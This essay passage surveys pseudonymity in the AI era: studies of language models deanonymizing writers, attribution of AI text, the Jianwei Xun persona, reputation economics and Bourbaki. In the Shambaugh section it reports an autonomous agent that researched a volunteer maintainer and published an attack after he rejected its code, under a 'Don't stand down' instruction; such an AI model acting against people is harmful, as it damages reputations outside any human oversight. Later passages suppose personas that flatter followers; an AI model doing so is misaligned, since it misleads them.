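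Both men denied it. Furber did not dispute the resemblance but said that Q's messages had changed the way he and others wrote. The objection is fair in principle, but an admirer is more likely to copy catchphrases than patterns of letters. Naming the two men did not end the messages, which resumed under Q's name in June 2022 after eighteen months without a post.

Stylometry that compares a text with a list of suspects can also mislead, because it finds the nearest match even when the real author is not on the list. In 2026 the reporter John Carreyrou tried to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* recounts that computerised stylometry gave him unsatisfactory results. He then turned to hyphenation mistakes, British spellings and coincidences in people's lives, and settled on the computer scientist Adam Back,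 who denies being Nakamoto.

### Identification for a few dollars

Until recently, identifying someone in this way took an expert, a list of suspects and a lot of patience. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of the work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a study led by researchers at ETH Zurich and the AI safety research programme MATS. Their system summarised a person's posts as a profile, including hints about their job, location and interests. It then searched the web for people who fitted the profile and checked the most likely ones, and it could decline to answer if none was convincing.

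So that they could check the system's answers, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The system named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. Its recall, the share of all targets it correctly identified, was 67 per cent. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

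In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched for the Hacker News accounts that matched a set of LinkedIn profiles. With 1,000 accounts to search, they found 68 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision, and with 89,000 accounts they still found 55 per cent. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent. It needs facts already arranged in a table, whereas a language model can extract them from ordinary conversation.

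People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that they are probably easier to find than most. The system relied mainly on what people disclosed about themselves, so it has less evidence about a writer who never mentions a job or a city.

The journalist Kelsey Piper showed that an AI model can identify a writer from style and subject, without any search. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reports that a version of Anthropic's model Claude named her as the most likely author of a 125-word passage from an unpublished political column. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier, but it needed about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. A friend repeated the first test on his own computer and got the same result. The model's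 explanations for its guesses were often nonsense.

Other writers had mixed results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who found that the model needed 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 of another to identify her. In *Claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from familiar topics than from style. Writers' tests of their own drafts also tend to overstate the danger, because people who write about AI for a living have published a great deal.

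*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that AI models can identify anonymous writers. The study used 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. One of the team had helped to run the conference, so he could check the answers without showing the reviews to the others. With no web access and no list of suspects, Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. Given the conference's public list of reviewers, it named the right one for 76 per cent of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

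The model did best on people whose writing was probably in its training data. It named the username behind 69 per cent of Reddit comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by people with none. Extra computing effort made little difference for writers already familiar to the model and helped most with those who were slightly familiar, so the number of people at risk of being identified will probably grow as models improve.

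### What this does to human pen names

Someone who has published a lot under their own name can no longer count on a pseudonym to hide them. Piper found that the model could not identify friends who had published little, although it sometimes guessed other members of their social circle. For now, an academic who anonymously reviews a rival's paper is more exposed than a nurse who has never published anything and complains anonymously about her hospital, unless the nurse's complaint includes enough details about her life to identify her.

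Rewriting a text with AI partly hides its author. Desai and colleagues had Google's model Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of their texts, then asked it and Claude Opus 5.5 who had written the new versions. On one set of private reviews, each model named the right author about 15 per cent of the time, down from about 41 per cent. Many of the remaining clues were in the content, which nobody can disguise without changing what they wanted to say. Ordinary chatbot use may also blur people's styles unintentionally. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts which found that writing had become more uniform since ChatGPT appeared.

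A model's guess about who wrote a text is weak evidence in court. It would not have helped the Dublin council, which already knew whom to suspect and needed a sworn witness. But an employer, a stalker or a police state may act on suspicion alone, and they can now get a guess for a few dollars instead of offering a £300 reward. Pasting a text into a chatbot also avoids the steps in *Dendrite* and *Cahill*, which apply when someone asks a court to order a company to give up a name.

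Wrong guesses matter more for the same reason. If Lermen and colleagues had been hunting government critics, their 25 errors would have meant that 25 people were accused of something they had not written, with no notice and no chance to object. In 2024, reporters in Venezuela hid behind computer-generated presenters. If they wrote their own scripts, an official with enough of their earlier work could now try to identify them by comparing the two, and might blame a colleague with a similar writing style.

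### Style can lead to a developer

An AI persona can be traced in a different way, because its model's writing habits turn up wherever people use that model. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) explains that models pick up stylistic regularities in training, which may persist even under very different instructions. To test whether these reveal a text's source, Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers and asked other models who had written each one. The best three named the right developer for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. For the other eight developers, none was right more than 35 per cent of the time.

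Naming the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so correctly for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three best models attributed to Claude nearly every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, possibly because Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. Someone who relied on style to decide which company to sue could easily choose the wrong one.

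Even if investigators identify the right company, it may have millions of customers. If it kept records, it could search them for the text, and a court might order it to. But if the operator ran an open model on a private computer, there would be no company records to search. The technique that identifies people from their own prose mostly fails when a machine writes for them, because the text carries little trace of the operator. In a collection of 1,559 published peer reviews, a detector flagged 770 as AI-generated, and models identified the human reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of those.

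Attribution by style can also point to someone innocent. Desai and colleagues asked a model to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45 per cent of the 166 users whom the model knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user. Rousseau blamed the wrong Genevan for Voltaire's pamphlet by mistake, but an operator who wanted to incriminate a rival could now try to produce the evidence deliberately.

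### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI persona harmed Scott Shambaugh, who tried to find out who was behind it. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. Matplotlib required human involvement in new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February and records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

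In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Most of those came from places where people had linked directly to the agent's post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought this showed accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame for the article, though they did not know whom to blame for the agent's attack.

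He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, as long as they could prove they controlled the account. Meanwhile he examined the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period, which suggested that nobody was typing its output.

The operator waited six days before coming forward anonymously. In a statement published on The Shamblog, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. Their messages to it were usually five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and after the complaints they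 had told the agent only to act more professionally. They did not explain why they had left it running for another six days.

In the statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," almost certainly leaving out a "not". In court, a lawyer could have cleared that up with one question, but Shambaugh had no way to compel an answer.

He considered three explanations and put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval. It had already been running a blog, it produced long posts faster than a person could, and the factual errors looked like a machine's. Its posts also had straight apostrophes and the headings, dashes and even tone typical of AI prose, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor.

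Shambaugh gave 20 per cent to the possibility that the operator had ordered or approved the attack. The operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, had good reason to play down their part, and could have made up the whole statement. He gave the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that a human was posing as an AI. Nothing quite like this had happened before, and one study had estimated that people were behind 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents. These are only Shambaugh's estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence against his preferred explanation as well as for it.

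Even under the most likely explanation, it is unclear who was responsible for the agent's temper. OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that describes their personality. Rathbun's included the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator may have written those lines, but agents can also edit their own files, and the operator could not say when some of the lines had appeared. Style helps only partly, since some lines have human spelling mistakes and others read like a machine's. If the agent wrote the line that led to the attack, even a truthful operator under oath could not tell a court who had intended it.

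Courts can avoid that puzzle by asking whether the operator took care. Someone who tells an agent to respond without asking first has decided not to read what it publishes, much like the German editors who deliberately left risky articles unread. A private person suing for libel in the United States usually has to prove only negligence. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, he would have to prove actual malice, and the unanswered question about the soul file would matter a great deal.

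Shambaugh could have tried to identify the operator by asking a court to order GitHub to hand over what it knew about the account, but the court might have refused. Under *Cahill*, he would have needed evidence that the post made false statements of fact, and a charge of "gatekeeping" sounds more like an opinion. The duty to notify the speaker would also have been strange to carry out, because the agent might have replied to a notice on its blog before the operator saw it.

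Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went quiet. Public pressure probably stopped this persona without revealing the operator's name, but the operator could still set up another.

### Jianwei Xun, philosopher

The search for Jianwei Xun needed no forensic tools. *Ipnocrazia* ("Hypnocracy"), an essay on how the powerful manipulate people's sense of reality, reached Italian bookshops on 15 January 2025. The publisher, Tlon, presented Xun as a young philosopher from Hong Kong. According to El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, the book went through three reprints in a month, and the French newspaper Le Figaro interviewed its author. Participants at a conference in Cannes discussed the theory, and the Spanish newspaper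 El País reported on it.

Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian magazine L'Espresso, tried several times to arrange an interview with Xun. Limón (2025) explains in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* that Minardi eventually traced the book to Andrea Colamedici, its supposed translator and a founder of Tlon. He had written it with the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude. Minardi's article appeared on 4 April. On the same day the French journal Le Grand Continent, which had printed an essay by Xun, published an interview in which "Xun" described himself as a device born of a dialogue between Colamedici and AI.

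Colamedici's style might eventually have given him away, though the AI systems would have obscured it. A reporter found him faster by asking to speak to the author. That method can fail, because a persona can answer questions in writing, as in Le Figaro's interview, and better tools may soon let one answer them on a video call. The title page also helped, because Tlon was a real publisher with an address and the translator was one of its founders. If a persona publishes only on social media, there is no translator for a reporter to contact.

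*Jianwei Xun*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, asks who is responsible for the book and argues that the name was more than a pseudonym because it stood for a mixture of human and machine. A commenter replied that Colamedici was the author for practical purposes and Xun was his pseudonym, whatever tools he had used. The commenter has the better argument. Colamedici devised the persona, worked on the text with the AI and published it, so it is clear who intended the words, whereas with MJ Rathbun it is not.

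It is less clear that he broke any rule. Limón reported that failing to disclose the AI's part violated the European Union's AI Act, but the labelling duties did not apply until August 2026. Even now, Tlon could argue that it reviewed the text and held editorial responsibility for it, which exempts a publisher from labelling. Neither the duty nor the exemption covers the invented biography, which probably did more to get the book taken seriously than concealing the AI did. In his translator's note, Colamedici wrote of "the immediate sensation of being in front of something rare".

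Colamedici suffered little from the exposure. El País took down its article about the theory, but Tlon's *Hypnocracy* (2025), the publisher's page for the book, now calls the affair a performance that proved the book's thesis and lists the press coverage it received, from the New York Times to Le Monde. Work also kept appearing under Xun's name. That autumn the French magazine Purple ran the essay *hypnocracy* (2025), with a note explaining that Colamedici and a set of language models had created him.

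## A pen name's reputation as something to lose

Nobody exposed Junius while he was writing to the London newspapers, but he still protected his pen name's reputation. When critics attacked passages in his letters, a correspondent called "Philo Junius" defended those passages. In the collected edition of 1772, Junius admitted that he was also Philo Junius and called the deception innocent.

A writer who uses the same pen name for years builds a record that readers can judge even if they know nothing else about the writer. Trust builds slowly, and one proven lie can destroy it and force the writer to start again under an unknown name. That prospect can restrain a writer whom no court or reporter can find, as long as the name is worth keeping.

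A new name has no record, so readers look for other clues. In 1722 the sixteen-year-old Benjamin Franklin slipped letters from an invented widow, Silence Dogood, under the door of his brother's Boston newspaper. Little's *Silence Dogood Rides Again* quotes the first letter, in which the widow observes that people will not praise or criticise a work until they know whether its author is "a Schollar or a Leather Apron Man". Franklin therefore gave her a life story, including a birth at sea and a marriage to the minister she had worked for. He had little to lose when he dropped her after six months. He had much more to lose with "Richard Saunders", the name on the almanac he sold every year for a quarter of a century, because customers who felt cheated one year could refuse to buy the next year's edition.

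Little is a historian who blogs as "Historiann", and most of her commenters also use pen names. Regular readers recognise them because their interests and personalities stay much the same. When an assistant professor sent in an unsigned account of being refused maternity leave, a commenter called "clarissa" found it too melodramatic to believe. The professor had no record on the blog, but Little had made her write from her university email address, so Little could vouch that she was at least a real academic.

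### When new names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when people can change their names whenever they like. It describes a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with invented troubles. When the members expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group expelled her she moved on to another. In another case, a supposed fifteen-year-old deceived about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many of the parents stopped posting, and the group began checking that its members had premature babies, which put off some newcomers.

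In their mathematical model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but not who is using it. In every round some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round by cheating them back, so cheating brings no gain. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. In theory, players could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. But then a single player who was malicious or pressed the wrong key would end cooperation for everybody.

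Friedman and Resnick found that a convention they call "paying your dues" survives such accidents. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the established player has to cheat in a little under 60 per cent of these meetings, which is just enough to cancel the advantage of cheating and coming back under a new name. Newcomers accept the convention because they will soon be established themselves. People who traded Magic cards online had a similar custom, where the trader without a reputation sent his card first and hoped the other would reciprocate.

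The convention is wasteful because honest newcomers suffer along with returning cheats. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average gain per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent names. If α is one tenth, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. Established players must always do better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to maintain this gap is to transfer gains from newcomers to established players.

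Charging for each new name would also deter cheats, but a fee high enough to stop rich cheats may shut out honest poor people. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary certify one lifelong pseudonym per person in each forum, without ever learning what it is. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes the chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter and shows it to the forum. Encryption can do the same electronically.

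In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, other members could shun a cheat's only certified name without anyone learning who the cheat was. If hackers broke into the intermediary that certified the names, they would find out who had asked for a pseudonym but not what anyone had written under it. South Korean websites, by contrast, had to store users' real identities alongside their comments. Makridis (2026) models a modern version of the scheme in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* and finds that conduct can improve when penalties attach to a lasting pseudonym and its user has future access, reputation or voting rights at stake.

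### What it costs to abandon a name

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains only one extra point, so modest dues are enough to deter cheating. A lie told to a large audience can be worth far more. The following figures are illustrative and not taken from any study.

Suppose a columnist's trusted pen name earns 10 in each period, in money or influence. The columnist's discount factor is 0.9, which means that income one period away is worth 0.9 of the same income today, income two periods away is worth 0.81, and so on. A new name earns nothing for its first 5 periods, until readers come to trust it. If the columnist tells a profitable lie now, and readers find out and desert the name, the columnist starts again next period with nothing. The loss is

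10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 36.9.

A lie that brings in 30 isn't worth telling, but one that brings in 50 is. The result depends heavily on how long a new pen name has to wait.

| Situation | Cost of abandoning the name |
|---|---|
| A new name earns 10 at once | 0 |
| A new name earns nothing for 5 periods | 36.9 |
| A new name earns nothing for 10 periods | 58.6 |
| No new name ever earns anything | 90 |
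| A 5-period wait, with the earnings split over 20 names | 1.8 for each name |

Even a writer who could never start again would profit from a lie worth more than 90. A writer who cares less about the future has less to lose, and one who plans to stop writing anyway loses nothing. With a 5-period wait, lowering the discount factor to 0.5 reduces the loss from 36.9 to 9.7.

An operator who splits the same earnings over 20 names earns 0.5 from each, so losing one of them costs about 1.8. If a lie pays in proportion to its audience, splitting doesn't make lying more worthwhile, because each name reaches only a twentieth of the readers. But some lies pay the same from a small account as from a large one. A false rumour about a company, for example, might earn 10 if newspapers pick it up. The columnist with one name would not risk 36.9 for that, but the operator with 20 names would risk 1.8.

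If trust depends mainly on how long a name has existed, the operator can also prepare spare names in advance by posting harmless remarks under them. When readers abandon one name, the next is ready, so the operator loses almost nothing by lying until the spares run out. If readers believe the 20 names belong to different people, the operator can also use them to vouch for one another, as Junius did with Philo Junius.

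### Trusted for what?

The illustration assumes that readers discover every lie at once and leave. *Seller Reputation*, a review of the economic research by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), finds that whether reputation keeps sellers honest depends on how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how quickly they learn from what happens, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. In political followings, that response is often weak. Q's early posts predicted that the police were about to arrest Hillary Clinton. They didn't, and Q's audience grew anyway.

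A reputation for doing one thing well may also be a poor guide to whether someone will do another. *Re: subjective names and MITM* (1995), a message to a cryptography mailing list, considered unnamed programmers known for good free software. If someone paid one of them 500 dollars in advance and never received the program, the programmer would probably not get another advance but would still be known for good free software. That reputation was therefore poor security for the advance.

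Bar-Isaac and Tadelis also note that an expert's customers may be unable to tell good advice from bad even afterwards, which tempts the expert to tell them what they expect to hear. Whoever writes under a pen name faces the same temptation when followers want their opinions confirmed, because an honest correction could drive away more readers than a lie.

Reputation can work in two ways. It can be evidence about something fixed, such as a chef's talent, which customers learn about by eating at the restaurant. It can also be a motive, as when a chef buys fresh ingredients because customers would otherwise stop coming. Readers of a pen name usually rely on both. They think the writer knows the subject and would not want to spoil a good name.

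### Names that change hands

A writer may also sell the name. Tadelis (1999), *What's in a Name?*, analysed firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers can't see when the owner changes. He showed that people will always trade such names, and that there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy the good ones, because customers would then trust a good name completely and bad firms would want to buy one too. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

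Pen names could be more reliable if their owners can sell them. A columnist about to retire has no future earnings to protect, but would still avoid a scandal that lowered the price of the name. Friedman and Resnick cite a later model by Tadelis in which the prospect of a sale has this effect. Filipovich (2000) studied several other economies with poorly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve what customers got, and could make it worse.

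Q may be a pen name that changed hands without an announcement. If the stylometric findings were right, followers who trusted Q for the early messages were soon giving a second man credit for the first man's work. Because they didn't know the writer had changed, they had no chance to decide whether they trusted the new one.

### Three sets of rules at the Huffington Post

There is less evidence about how people behave under pen names in practice. The largest study used comments on the Huffington Post, an American news site that changed its identity rules twice. Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily switch to another, and the site struggled with trolls who ran several accounts. After that, new users had to verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still show an invented name. From June 2014, all comments went through Facebook, under the name and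 picture on the user's profile.

For *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles from the beginning of 2013 to early 2015. They scored the comments for "cognitive complexity", which is meant to capture how many sides of an issue a writer sees and how well the writer connects them. Software calculated the score by counting words. Long words raised it, as did words that express causes ("because"), tentative conclusions ("perhaps") or thought ("believe"). Negations and words that express certainty ("absolutely") lowered it. Earlier studies had found that the score tracks how far speakers justify their opinions. But the software counts every "because", however bad the reason that follows, and the score does not measure politeness or truth.

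Comments scored highest in the middle period, when people had lasting names that were not necessarily their own. That could have happened just because the trolls had left, so Moore and colleagues looked separately at the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. These commenters' scores rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, another study had found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Scores fell after the switch to real names among the 8,805 people the researchers could follow into that period, but they could link only accounts that had already used a Facebook picture.

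Moore and colleagues suggest that people with lasting pseudonyms have to answer to the other commenters, while people on Facebook also write for friends and relatives and may be less inclined to argue with opponents. They call this speculative. Their study had no control group, and the site they studied may have changed how it moderated comments at the same time.

The result is also hard to apply to a writer nobody can find, because in the middle period each newly verified pen name had a Facebook account behind it. People whom the site had banned could not easily return, and that may have caused the improvement, rather than anyone's wish to protect a good name. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that people always argue better under their real names. It also fits Véliz's argument in *Online Masquerade* for redesigning the internet around pseudonyms, so that desirable speech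 has few repercussions and undesirable speech has appropriate ones.

### Satoshi Nakamoto

In 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a paper describing Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank. Nakamoto released the first version of the software and discussed it with other programmers online until 2011. *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Nakamoto may hold about 1.1 million bitcoins, an estimate based on public transaction records. At the 2025 peak price, that many would have been worth about 139 billion dollars, making Nakamoto the twelfth-richest person in the world. Most of the coins have never moved.

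Nobody can make Nakamoto explain anything, but the coins might give Nakamoto something to lose. If people discovered that the inventor had built a secret weakness into Bitcoin, the price would probably collapse, and Nakamoto's fortune would go with it. Friedman and Resnick mention a similar device, a deposit that a pseudonymous player forfeits for bad behaviour. An authority would decide when to take that deposit, whereas Nakamoto's loss would come only through the market. Outsiders can't tell whether Nakamoto is dead or has lost the keys, and in either case the coins do not restrain anyone. Bitcoin's users could live with this uncertainty because anyone could inspect the software and other programmers soon took over its maintenance.

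A valuable name with no visible owner also attracts people who want it. The Australian computer scientist Craig Wright said for years that he was Nakamoto, and sued 26 Bitcoin developers over rights he claimed in the original paper and the record of transactions. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance, a non-profit group, asked the High Court in London to rule that he was not Nakamoto. Peters & Peters' *High Court rules that self-proclaimed bitcoin creator is not 'Satoshi Nakamoto'* quotes Mr Justice Mellor's declarations, made after a six-week trial in early 2024, that Wright did not write the Bitcoin paper and was not the person who used the pseudonym from 2008 to 2011.

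The judge published his full reasons on 20 May 2024 in Mellor (2024), *COPA -v- Wright*. Wortley (2024), in *COPA v Wright*, a lawyer's summary, reports that the judge found Wright had committed forgery "on a grand scale" and barred him from bringing further lawsuits anywhere in the world based on his claim to be Nakamoto. Wright sued again within months. Lambert (2024), in *Contempt of Court*, describes how the alliance took him back to court that December. Mellor found him in contempt and gave him a suspended prison sentence. The court could punish Wright because he had made the claim under his own name. The real Nakamoto did not have to appear, and could have settled the matter far more easily by signing a message with an early Bitcoin key.

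Journalists have done no better than Wright at establishing who Nakamoto is. Newsweek named a Californian, Dorian Nakamoto, in 2014, and a television documentary named a young Canadian programmer in 2024. Fortune (2026) describes both identifications as mistakes. The latest major attempt is John Carreyrou's April 2026 New York Times article about Adam Back. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Carreyrou searched 134,308 posts from three mailing lists and found that Back shared 67 of Nakamoto's 325 unusual hyphenations, nearly twice as many as anyone else.

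That made Back the nearest match on those lists, but the real author may hardly have used them. In *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) was undecided: "The article is convincing, but it's written to be convincing." Huxiu still treated the question as open in December 2026, noting that studies of Nakamoto's style had reached quite different answers and that one had ranked Wright high.

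A signature made with one of Nakamoto's early keys is still the best available proof of being Nakamoto, but it may not stay reliable. Huxiu cites a Google study from March 2026 which estimated that a quantum computer could break Bitcoin's cryptography with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. Many of Nakamoto's early coins have exposed public keys, and such a machine could use them to work out the private keys. Its owner could then produce valid signatures. Bitcoin can move to safer cryptography, but if Nakamoto waited too long to sign, they would have no reliable way to prove a connection to the name.

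### Copying, restarting, selling and upgrading a persona

A human pen name normally has one writer, whose habits and knowledge change slowly. An AI persona consists of a name, an account, some instructions and a model, and an operator can replace any of them separately.

Anyone who obtains a persona's instructions and uses the same model can make a second character with the same voice. An impostor could use this copy to exploit the original's followers or discredit the original. The operator could sign genuine posts cryptographically, as Nakamoto could have done, but few followers would check. An operator who runs several copies under one name, however, has more to lose, because a lie by any copy damages the trust that all of them depend on.

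The person behind a persona loses little by starting over if a new persona can find an audience quickly. Jean Philanthrope, the AI-made boxer, found one within days, so his waiting period, as the illustration uses the term, was close to zero. Friedman and Resnick's players have reason to suspect strangers because they lose something whenever they trust a cheat. A person who watches a fake boxer for twenty seconds loses almost nothing, and the platform recommends him regardless of how long he has existed. Followers who later buy his cryptocurrency token risk losing money, but by then the persona already looks established.

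Some Reddit forums still make newcomers prove themselves by requiring karma or a minimum account age, as Khachaturov and colleagues describe. AI accounts may earn karma easily. The same paper cites an experiment on a Reddit debate forum in which AI-written arguments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Account age is harder to fake, but an operator can create accounts early and wait. Reputation does least to restrain a persona that has not built one, such as MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer.

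Selling an AI persona could be harder to detect than selling a human pen name. Q's style apparently changed with the writer, but someone who buys a persona with its instructions can keep its voice by using the same model. If the buyer then adds an instruction to recommend a certain investment, readers will get that advice in the voice they have trusted for years. Tadelis's customers couldn't notice a new owner either, but an owner who made worse products would eventually spoil the name, while the buyer of a persona may only need to deceive its followers once.

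A change of model can make a record misleading even if the owner stays the same. Two years of accurate answers from an AI health adviser are evidence about the model that wrote them, and a cheaper replacement may invent things that the old one did not. Followers sometimes notice the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people missed the old model's manner that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They could complain because OpenAI had announced the change, which an anonymous operator might not do. Followers are also more likely to notice a colder tone than a higher rate of errors. Anthropic's newsletter Claude's Corner avoids the problem by publishing only one retired model's essays.

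### Whose reputation is at stake

When a company runs a persona openly, the company's reputation is at stake as well as the character's. If one character does something disgraceful, customers may come to distrust all the company's others, a risk that the operator with 20 unconnected names avoids. The company also can't shed its name as easily as it can delete a character. In November 2025, after lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits alone might have been enough to prompt the change, so it is unclear from this case how much reputation contributed.

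A company may still decide that a persona's misconduct will do it little harm. Customers who depend on its other products may stay, and people who talk to a companion chatbot every day may be reluctant to give it up. The company could also publish a risky character under another brand, so that most of the audience never connects the character to the company. And since customers often reward a persona for agreeing with them, concern for the persona's reputation could lead a company to make it flatter them.

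As in the illustration, the hidden operator of a persona like "Jessica Foster" risks only the account's future earnings. Losing a million followers was a real loss, but it was small compared with the income from paying followers if a new soldier persona with a different face could attract as many within a few months. Platforms can increase the loss by making new accounts wait longer to be recommended, though honest newcomers would have to wait too.

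An ownerless persona has nobody whose future depends on its name. If its program pays for a server with money from followers, and they leave after catching it lying, the money runs out and the program stops. That prospect would restrain the program only if it could predict the loss and change its behaviour. A program built to keep its followers might do so, but it would be learning what keeps them, which is not necessarily what is true. Whether the persona could legally own property, and so have something to forfeit, depends on whether it can be a legal person.

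The program's record could still be useful as evidence. If nobody can sell the program, change its instructions or replace its model, its past accuracy on a subject is a fair guide to its future accuracy on that subject, at least until the world changes. In one respect, readers might have more reason to rely on it than on a human columnist with an equally good record, because the columnist may be planning to retire and could then profit from a lie without needing to protect a reputation.

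## How collective authors control their own members

When several people share a pen name, any of them can ruin their shared reputation while bearing only part of the loss. The three men behind Publius soon stopped reading each other's drafts. Other groups have watched their members more closely, and the French mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki were among the strictest.

### Nicolas Bourbaki

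In 1934 André Weil and Henri Cartan were teaching calculus at the University of Strasbourg from a textbook they thought poor. Cartan kept asking how to present the material, so Weil suggested that they write a replacement. About ten mathematicians began to meet and agreed that nobody would get individual credit. In the summer of 1935 they chose the name Nicolas Bourbaki. The real Bourbaki was a nineteenth-century general, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Secret Math Society Known Simply as Nicolas Bourbaki*. The first volume of the group's *Elements of Mathematics* appeared in 1939, and the group still exists.

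Armand Borel, a Swiss member for twenty years, described Bourbaki's methods in *Twenty-Five Years with Nicolas Bourbaki, 1949–1973* (1998). Members usually met three times a year, for a week or two. One of them read a draft aloud, line by line, while the rest interrupted. Nobody chaired the meeting, and after his first evening Borel described the discussion as "two or three monologues shouted at top voice".

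In Bourbaki, a specialist wrote the first draft of a chapter, but the group could ask anyone to write the next, and a chapter might go through six or more drafts. Publication needed unanimous agreement, so any member could block a chapter. Seniority didn't help much. Weil, who had proposed the project, once submitted more than 260 pages built on an idea he called "nearby points", and another member added about 150 pages, but Bourbaki never published anything on the idea.

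One of Bourbaki's mottoes was "the control of the specialists by the nonspecialists". According to MacTutor's *Bourbaki*, every subcommittee had to include non-specialists from the start. They often threw out refinements that only an expert would enjoy. They also cut most of the informal hints meant to help readers, because the hints turned out to be vague under questioning. Jean Dieudonné, who prepared about thirty volumes for the printer, wrote them all in a style he had adopted for Bourbaki. Someone trying to tell the members apart by their writing habits, as statisticians did with Hamilton and Madison, would have had little evidence to use.

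Members of Bourbaki had to retire at fifty. Borel believed that the founders had agreed on this early, but it had little effect until 1956, when Weil announced his retirement in a letter. After that, Borel says, the group followed the rule strictly. The encyclopedia entry *Nicolas Bourbaki* reports the doubts of the historian Liliane Beaulieu, who never found the rule in writing and pointed to exceptions. Whether or not it was a formal rule, it stopped the founders from controlling the name for life.

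The veto also slowed the group's work. In March 1957 Alexander Grothendieck, a gifted younger member, objected that a draft rested on inadequate foundations. Three months later he brought two long drafts and warned that much more algebra would be needed. Other members feared that they would spend years on foundations. The group took about a year to settle on a compromise, and Borel thought it never fully regained its momentum. When members of a group like this disagree, it is more likely to publish nothing than to publish a bad book.

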